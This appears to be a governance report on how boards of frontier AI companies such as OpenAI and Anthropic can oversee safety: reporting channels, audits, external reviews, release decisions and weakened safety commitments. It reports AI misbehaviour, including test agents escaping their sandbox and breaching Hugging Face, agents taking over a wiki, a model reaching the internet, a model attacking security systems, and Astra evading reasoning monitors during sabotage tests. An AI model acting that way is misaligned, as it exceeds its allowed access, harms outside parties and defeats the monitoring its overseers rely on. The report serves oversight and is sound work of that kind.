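Yoshino and Lemos, the two Oversight Board members who want AI companies to accept outside oversight, recommend that overseers serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, so that a company cannot replace them all after an unwelcome decision. They criticize the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees for this reason. They also want overseers to have a duty to act and to publish their reasons. They would require the company to respond publicly even to advice it is free to reject.

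The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to remove a post or leave it up, and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That suggests public advice can influence a company that has no obligation to follow it. But the figure includes both easy and difficult recommendations, and partial adoption could mean very little.

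Meta gave its Oversight Board binding power over individual posts, but the board's wider recommendations were only advisory. An AI company could similarly let a safety committee halt a single release but only advise on how fast the company trains new models. The drawback is that the pace of development might affect safety more than any one release.

Some of the Oversight Board's methods would not suit an AI company well. Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a developer cannot undo an attack carried out with its model, so a safety committee often has to decide before the harm occurs and with less evidence. Members from many countries would bring a wider range of views, though a large group would be harder to convene at short notice. Publishing reasons is also riskier for an AI company, because explaining why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it. Still, the public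 learned about the SSC's delays from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit, and regular disclosure would be better. A committee could publish its reasons several months after each decision and leave out technical details that would still be dangerous.

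## Getting safety staff's findings and concerns to the board

A safety committee can act only on problems it hears about, and most of what it hears comes through managers. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors can also hear from internal auditors, external evaluators, staff who raise concerns in confidence, and a safety officer who reports to the board. These channels tend to fail in different circumstances, so a board that uses several is less likely to miss something serious.

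### Why one route is not enough

Suppose a tester's concern has to go through a team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive to reach the board. If each of these four people passed on 80% of the serious concerns they received or raised (an invented figure), each would seem fairly reliable, but only 41% of serious concerns (0.8⁴) would reach the board.

An independent channel from the tester straight to the board, even one that worked only half the time, would catch half of the 59% of findings lost on the way up, so about 70% would reach the board. Raising the reliability of all four handovers from 80% to 90% would achieve less, because only 66% would arrive.

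A direct channel helps less if both routes fail for the same reason, such as when testers fear losing their jobs or don't recognize the danger. If the direct channel caught only a fifth of the lost concerns, 53% in total would reach the board. Directors would also receive some complaints that a good manager could have resolved, so somebody would have to sort them.

The table compares the five channels. The entries for managers' reports, external reviews and staff reports follow Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. The other two describe arrangements a board could adopt.

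| Channel | Who writes | Who can edit | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' risk report | The company's specialists | The chief executive and safety officer, who approve it | The board and the trustees | Every three to six months |
| Safety officer's report | The officer | Nobody else, if it goes straight to directors | The safety committee | At every meeting, and immediately in an emergency |
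| Internal audit report | The auditors | The head of audit, after managers comment | The board or a committee | Anything from yearly to continuously |
| External review | The evaluator | The evaluator, but the company can keep confidential details out of the public version | The public, including directors | When the trustees ask, and in some other cases |
| Confidential staff report | An employee | An investigator adds findings | A chosen executive, then the board | Quarterly updates, and promptly if confirmed and serious |

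### Regular reports from managers

Anthropic's main safety document for directors is its Risk Report. Specialists draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the models. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the colleagues' feedback to the board and the trustees.

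The feedback may be the most useful part for a director, because it can include objections that did not change the report. Anthropic also promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. A tester can therefore check what directors have read and object if it is wrong. Other companies could copy this with very little effort.

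An internal critic has more influence if their objections reach directors under their own name. Anthropic tried this in a practice run before the current rules. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models' own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Two other Anthropic researchers wrote a separate review, which the company published with the report. Comments on a draft are easier to lose, because the people writing the report can decide which ones to act on.

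The main weakness of Anthropic's process is that directors usually get the report after the two executives have made their decision. If a decision rests heavily on marginal risk, however, the board and the trustees must approve it first. Anthropic may also start using a much riskier model internally between reports. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing the extra risk, and discuss in the next Risk Report whether the decision was reasonable. Both come after the model is in use, so they may help directors prevent only later mistakes.

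A committee can improve managers' reports by deciding what goes into them. It could require the same few items each time:

- tests that staff planned but did not finish, and why;
- any conclusion on which the testers and their managers disagreed;
- results that changed between the first draft and the final report;
- for each incident, the date somebody first noticed it and the date it reached a senior manager.

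Those two dates would show directors how slowly bad news travels, even when each incident turned out to be minor.

### A safety officer with direct access

A safety officer can warn directors between reports. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is well placed to do this because the job includes approving decisions about models, reviewing major contracts and overseeing resources for the framework. But an officer who approved a release along with the chief executive may be reluctant to tell directors it was a mistake, so ideally the person who warns the board would not also approve these decisions.

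The framework requires the officer to send Risk Reports to the board but gives the officer no explicit right to meet directors alone. US banking rules are stricter, requiring the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A frontier developer could adopt the same reporting line voluntarily.

The committee should see the officer alone at every regular meeting. If they meet privately only in a crisis, asking for a meeting amounts to accusing the chief executive of something. The officer also needs the committee chair's phone number and permission to use it without telling anyone first. None of this will help much if the chief executive can dismiss the officer without the committee's agreement.

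### Internal audit and the three lines of defense

Large companies often divide responsibility for managing risk into three lines of defense.

1. **People who run the controls.** At a frontier developer, they include the engineers who train models and maintain the isolated systems for testing them.
2. **People who check the controls.** Risk and compliance staff set standards, question the engineers' decisions and measure whether the controls work.
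3. **Internal audit.** Auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board.

Safety teams do not fit neatly into this scheme. Safeguards staff run the filters on a model, while capability testers check how dangerous it is. Both may work for the same head of safety, who would then be responsible for both the controls and the evidence that they work. An auditor could find out whether the testers ran the tests they had promised, and whether bad results appeared unaltered in the final report. Much of that work depends more on access to records than on expertise in AI.

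The December 2025 proposal *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sets out four choices for a board that wants an internal audit unit.

Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them or the company's decision-making. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts and may delay a release, and its results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Audits of decision-making cover who may approve a release and how staff escalate concerns. Decision-making audits cost the least and stay valid longest, so a board with no audit unit could sensibly start with them.

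A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. According to the proposal, having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists lets the company show its most sensitive material to fewer people, while the specialists add expertise and credibility.

**Frequency.** Audits can be yearly, quarterly, continuous or prompted by an event. The proposal cites a gap of about 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit might come after three releases that no auditor had examined. It recommends different schedules for different subjects, so a board could have auditors review its committees yearly and incident response quarterly.

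Auditors who see only policies and organization charts can confirm that a rule exists, but they need incident records and interviews to learn whether staff follow it. They may also need logs or code to check what staff tell them. Wider access increases the risk of a leak, which a company can reduce by giving auditors access in stages, setting time limits or having them read the most sensitive material in a secure environment.

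Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its framework. About once a year, it will also commission an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. The firm will not assess whether the outcomes were safe, and the framework does not specify who receives either review. Directors should ask to receive both reviews in full, directly from the people who wrote them.

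### External evaluators

External evaluators can criticize a company without risking a career there, but they depend on the company for access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It also reports experts' concern that the companies choose their own evaluators.

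In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in a tier that needs the company's approval to publish.

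Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw both, which would make METR's work harder.

#### METR's review of October 2026

METR had much less access when it reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

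Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

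A director who heard only that METR agreed with the "low" rating would miss the most important finding, which is that the risk is low because the model lacks certain abilities. The next model may have those abilities, and it may then be unsafe even if every safeguard stays the same. Anthropic's board should ask which missing abilities keep the risk low and how staff would notice a model gaining them. It should also ask what would keep the risk low after that, and whether that safeguard already works. Directors should read the internal version of the Risk Report too, because the public version gave a more favorable impression of the monitoring.

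METR's other reviews of Anthropic have been mixed. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the model Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear. But its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI taking over research.

In November METR returned to the subject with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The board should find out what Anthropic would have done differently if it had reached the same view in July.

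The public saw little of the evidence behind METR's more thorough work. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which may justify withholding the evidence from competitors but not from its own directors. A board committee should get the unredacted version and talk to the evaluators without managers present.

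Directors may also hear the company's side first. When Anthropic commissions a full review under its framework, it sends the Risk Report to evaluators within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The board could have the report for five weeks before it sees an outside opinion. Anthropic says it will try to have evaluators finish first. Until then, the committee could put off any decision that can safely wait.

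The framework requires a full external review in only two cases. The first is when the trustees ask for one. The second is when a Risk Report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A board that wants outside reviews more often would have to arrange them itself.

### Confidential reports by staff

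California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. The company must update the person who made the report every month. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

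SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against these employees for taking such concerns to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees. But these provisions may not cover an engineer who notices something alarming while doing other work, though other whistleblower laws might.

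All Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the company's safety framework, anonymously or under their names. They can send a report to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, a director must receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed problem and document what it finds. Directors get a quarterly update that includes unconfirmed reports, and prompt notice of any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk.

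If a company promptly notifies the board only of confirmed reports, directors may not hear about a danger while it is being investigated. For example, if an employee reports a dangerous breach the day after a quarterly update and the investigation takes ten weeks, the directors might hear nothing during that time, when the danger could be greatest. A company could fix this by telling the committee's chair within a day about any report that alleges severe danger, and labeling it as unconfirmed.

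Anthropic's procedure also covers only breaches of its framework. A tester who thinks the company is complying with a rule that is itself dangerous can't report that under the procedure, but might be able to use the channel that California requires. Companies could avoid this confusion by setting up a single channel for any serious safety concern and deciding afterwards which rules apply.

Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticizing the company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But retaliation can be hard to recognize because it may look like ordinary management. Someone might get a duller project or less computing power, or stop being invited to meetings. With the person's permission, a director could check on their job and pay six months and a year after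 the report.

Anonymity is also weaker in a small team. If only two people ran a test, a report that quotes its result will identify them to their manager. Whoever receives the report should agree with the employee on what to leave out before contacting anyone else.

A quarter with no reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that staff don't trust the channel. Directors could compare the number of reports with what staff say in anonymous surveys and exit interviews. Some people speak publicly only once they leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, spoke out when he resigned in October 2026, according to thezvi's blog post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A committee could offer a private conversation to every senior member of the safety team who resigns.

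### How OpenAI's warnings stalled in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and news reports show how the warnings moved through the company.

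- **Late May.** An internal team noticed agents going beyond the limits of their environment. The Bloomberg reporters Metz and Stone date the relevant activity to May 26.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and they traced it to the agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
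- **July 5.** The agents had caused an outage in an internal service the day before, and the company opened a security incident. The leaders of the response fixed several weaknesses but did not understand what the agents had been doing.
- **July 7.** OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Not For Private Gain.
- **July 11.** The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.
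- **July 19 to 21.** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the breach on July 20, and the next day it notified Hugging Face and told the public.

The warnings stopped far below the board. Forty days after the internal team noticed the agents' behavior, the people leading the security response still did not understand its significance. Better quarterly reports to directors would not have solved this, because the managers who write them may not have known either. An anonymous channel would have helped only if someone had realized the behavior was serious enough to report.

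The staff on call on June 27 might have decided differently if they had known what their colleagues saw in May. They were looking at one alert and could not have known that a break-in would follow. OpenAI concluded, with hindsight, that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. An internal auditor could have tested for this weakness beforehand by checking whether staff had clear rules on when to stop an evaluation and whom to tell.

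#### What the safety committee knew

OpenAI's SSC was involved by July 24, when the company said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident (Fortune, 2026). It is not publicly known when anyone first told the committee about the agents. In September, Not For Private Gain could not determine whether the SSC had played any part in the earlier decisions. The committee had no visible staff of its own, so it probably had to rely on others to tell it about the agents.

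The date the committee heard about the agents would show what needs fixing. If the committee heard before July 7, it had a chance to question the restart, and the public should know whether it did. If it heard only after July 20, the problem was that nobody told it sooner. OpenAI could publish the date without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

The outside investigation could not establish who knew what and when. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior, but their remit covered only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That excluded the signs in May, the decision on June 27 and the first days of the security response. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the problem. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could commission its own inquiry and choose investigators who do not report to the managers involved.

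OpenAI had also been slow to disclose an earlier incident, in which a large group of its agents took over a German wiki site. According to Nolan (2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and some employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The SSC may have known too, even though OpenAI had not told the public. Still, staff knew about both incidents long before outsiders did, so directors had good reason to ask what else staff had seen.

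#### The new rules

OpenAI has since set up its monitoring systems to automatically page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous or misaligned. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27 if the alert had counted as severe, because staff would have needed a reason to continue. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

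OpenAI's description of these changes gives no deadline for telling directors. The SSC could ask for a call to its chair within 24 hours whenever responders confirm a severe alert, and another before the activity restarts. Limiting the calls to confirmed alerts would avoid calling the chair about every false alarm. In 2026, even that rule would have worked only if somebody had recognized the severity in May, June or early July.

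A committee can test its reporting channels before it needs them. If the head of safety agrees, a tester could raise a realistic but invented alarm, and the chair could record how long it took to arrive and how much the message had changed. The company would have to tell responders it was a drill before they shut anything down. If the alarm never arrived, the committee could find out who stopped it and ask why.

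## Deciding whether a model may be trained, used or released

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive usually decides how to respond to a warning, alone or with another senior manager. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, while Anthropic's directors mostly learn of managers' decisions afterwards. Neither company's published rules clearly give directors a vote before a training run starts or before staff begin using a new model.

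### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" or "Critical" when its dangerous abilities pass certain thresholds. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. A release decision goes through four steps.

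1. Staff test the model and describe its abilities in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report covers the protections and how well they work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation.
3. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the decision.
4. The SSC can still halt the release under OpenAI's agreement with California.

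OpenAI also has a joint review board with Microsoft. The two reports record the evidence, but a director checking the decision would also need to see the advisory group's recommendation, any dissent, and a record of whether Altman followed the advice.

OpenAI's public account of Astra, its first Critical model, leaves out those last steps. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the rating on September 1 and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview published at launch names who approved the release or mentions the SSC.

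The decision involved a trade-off between better behavior and weaker monitoring. In one test without the usual safeguards, the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When researchers told Astra to attempt certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade those monitors. The SSC should have a record of who decided that the better behavior made up for the weaker monitoring, and why.

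OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This wording doesn't require managers to show either body any particular decision.

### How Anthropic decides

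At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and the responsible scaling officer jointly decide whether to approve a Risk Report. Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. A cautious rule would let either of them stop a model but require both to approve one.

The Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and why, which gives directors something specific to challenge. But the company doesn't have to issue one with each new model, so it could release two models between a January report and a June report without sending directors a new one. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analyzed before, but the policy doesn't require anyone to show the board that analysis first.

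Managers also largely control whether the rule on marginal risk gives the board and the trustees a vote, because it does so only if managers judge that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk. If they rate the risk as low, as they did for misaligned models in August, they don't need a vote, so managers who wanted to avoid one would have a reason to choose the lower rating. GovAI suggested requiring the board's approval before the release of any model above a set level of capability, which would be harder to avoid.

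### Training, internal use and release compared

The table shows what each company's published rules and statements provide for.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Part for directors or trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Alignment and security requirements throughout, with the strictest security for Critical models | The responsible scaling officer approves "relevant" development decisions | OpenAI's SSC may oversee it. Anthropic briefs its trustees on training |
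| Internal use | A safety review, including an alignment test that can block use | The officer approves relevant decisions. Much riskier models need a published analysis within 30 days | OpenAI's SSC may oversee it. Anthropic's board may first read about it in the next Risk Report |
| Public release | Altman or a delegate decides, after advice | Amodei and the officer decide | OpenAI's SSC can halt it. Anthropic's board and trustees vote only in marginal-risk cases |

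Boards review training and internal use less closely than release, partly because engineers start and stop training runs too often for a committee to study each one. A committee could still review the few runs that matter most, such as the largest of the year.

Amodei has proposed that the law require companies to complete a risk assessment every time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, which is more than Anthropic's own policy requires. Lifland (2026) supports the idea in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic's board could adopt this requirement without waiting for Congress, and ask to see each assessment before training or internal use begins.

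### The delays OpenAI's committee asked for

The best public evidence that a board committee can influence these decisions is still Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays that the SSC formally requested. In the May 12, 2026 transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that requests for information before the committee's final review had delayed models many other times.

Whether two formal requests is a lot depends on how many reviews the SSC conducted. The committee became independent in September 2024, about 20 months before Kolter testified. If it reviewed one major model every 110 days, the typical gap mentioned earlier, it would have reviewed five or six in that time and formally delayed about a third of them. If it also reviewed dozens of smaller updates, the proportion would be very small. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of reviews. Kolter testified before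 the Hugging Face breach and the release of Astra, so his testimony doesn't cover how the committee handled either.

A committee that rarely refuses anything may still be effective. Managers who expect hard questions may fix a model before they submit it, or decide not to submit it. A safety team may also prepare so well that the committee finds nothing to object to. But a committee that approves everything it receives would have the same list of approvals, so an outsider needs other records to judge whether a committee is effective.

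| Reason for few refusals | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Managers withdraw or change models before review because they expect the committee to object |
| Good preparation | Members ask hard questions and get full answers, and later tests and incidents reveal little that they missed |
| Automatic approval | Papers arrive just before launch, questions are mostly about timing, and known problems remain after approval |

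Suppose committees at two companies each approved 20 models and refused none. At the first company, managers read the committee's questions and then withdrew three other models and added safeguards to five of the 20. At the second, nothing changed between submission and approval. The first committee clearly made a difference. The second company might have had an excellent safety team or a careless committee, and an outside evaluator could help find out which by retesting a few of the approved models.

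Keeping such records takes little work. A committee's secretary could save the first version of each submission, the date it arrived, members' questions and any resulting changes. The secretary should also record what each delay achieved, because time spent fixing a safeguard is worth more than time spent waiting for a meeting.

### Changing the rules

A company can also approve a risky model by changing the rule that would have blocked it, so directors should examine changes to the safety framework as carefully as they examine releases.

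Some changes to safety frameworks attract little attention. Anthropic's framework used to rely on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. In 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level protections, without fully keeping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic also pointed out that it had defined which capabilities would require the fourth level, though not the detailed warning signs it had promised. The company did not highlight the change to this commitment in its main version history, but discussed it in a document linked from the same page.

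That same month, Anthropic narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks this level was meant to address. That may be correct, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the month the company first had to meet it.

#### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

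Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when it dropped its framework's implied commitment to pause training and release if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

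Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, but allows the change only if it does not increase the overall risk.

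Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The responsible scaling officer makes judgment calls about how to apply the policy, so a single employee might decide whether Anthropic must delay.

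Under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy's changelog does not record how directors voted in February or what the trustees advised. The trustees' appointees did not become a majority of the board until April.

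The trustees can reject a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, but under this procedure they cannot veto a change to the rule that gives them that power. To stop such a change, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

GovAI's reviewers worried that the February change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it to excuse weakening their own promises. They also criticized Anthropic for letting people believe the old commitment was firmer than it was. But they became more positive after studying the new version, partly because they valued the Risk Reports and doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not fulfill.

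That is a good reason to drop an unrealistic promise, but the change still makes a cautious director's job harder. Under the old framework, a director who wanted to stop a model could point to the company's own commitment. Now the director usually has to persuade colleagues without such a commitment. In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too, but the clarification does not require it to.

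#### A threshold that moved

In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Under the new definition, models do not qualify if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might continue.

A small change in the wording of this definition could soon determine whether the promise to delay applies. The threshold requires progress to double. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. This estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which concerns AI capabilities overall and uses a different baseline.

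Before approving such a change, directors could ask which current or planned models would have crossed the old threshold. They could also keep that threshold for any model already in training unless the safety committee agreed to an exception. This might occasionally force staff to use an outdated test, but it would stop managers from quietly adjusting the rules to suit a model they had already paid for.

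#### OpenAI's framework after Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no specific safeguards for Critical models, on the understanding that OpenAI would add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that the company had rated Astra Critical without adding them. The group said the framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a model at that point.

OpenAI paused much of the work, then wrote new security requirements, decided that it had met them and went ahead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised on August 18 to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. But two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under a framework that still didn't define what a Critical model needed. The company published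 a lot about those safeguards, and they may well have been good, but people who write a standard during a launch know which requirements would let the launch go ahead.

OpenAI has a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU requirements. Breaking these rules can lead to penalties in California. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and the promise to stop development at the Critical level, and applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases. The SSC should find out which document managers follow when the two differ.

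### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28. The company estimated that its new monitoring increased the computation needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

OpenAI soon had to stop again, halting training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet on September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. During the same period it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training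 company's latest AI model* reports. The halted rollout is strong evidence that staff can stop a release at OpenAI, though the report does not identify who made the decision.

OpenAI did not mention the board or the SSC in its August 18 and September 1 posts about the pauses. The committee could reasonably leave an emergency stop to staff, who can act in seconds, but it should take more interest in restarts. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Once work has stopped, waiting another day for the committee to review the evidence does relatively little harm.

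#### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely.

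Anthropic's plan included moving more than 100 technical staff from developing more capable models to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones.

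News reports of the announcement do not mention a vote by the directors or advice from the trustees. But most of the directors should have known about the delay by late October. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", as the blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*. US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the filing that contains its prospectus. Their signatures show that they had the chance to object, but not that anyone asked for their approval.

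The delay may slow dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days, and thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. The 14-day rule could matter more. If Anthropic kept it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, according to the group's model. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that directors should ask managers which work a pause will stop.

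Six weeks could still be valuable if staff use them to make the next model safer or harder to steal. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot check the dates and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The board could address the second problem if, before January, it listed what staff must finish before pretraining starts, and then had someone outside the pretraining team confirm that the work is done. METR's staff inside the company might be able to confirm the start date for outsiders.

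## Protecting the safety team's budget, staff and pay

Anthropic's plan for its delay included moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. Managers can also move staff away from safety work, and a team without enough people or computing power will have little to tell the board. Directors can set minimum levels of staff and computing power, control who runs the team, and make sure that nobody loses money over an unwelcome finding. These protections need to be specific. OpenAI made a promise in 2023 that was so vague that its own safety staff did not know what they were owed.

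### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. (Compute is the chip time needed to train and test models.) OpenAI described the team as its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not strictly promise Superalignment the whole amount.

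In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the Superalignment team received far less than 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said the team got its compute through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had been short from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

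The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining staff.

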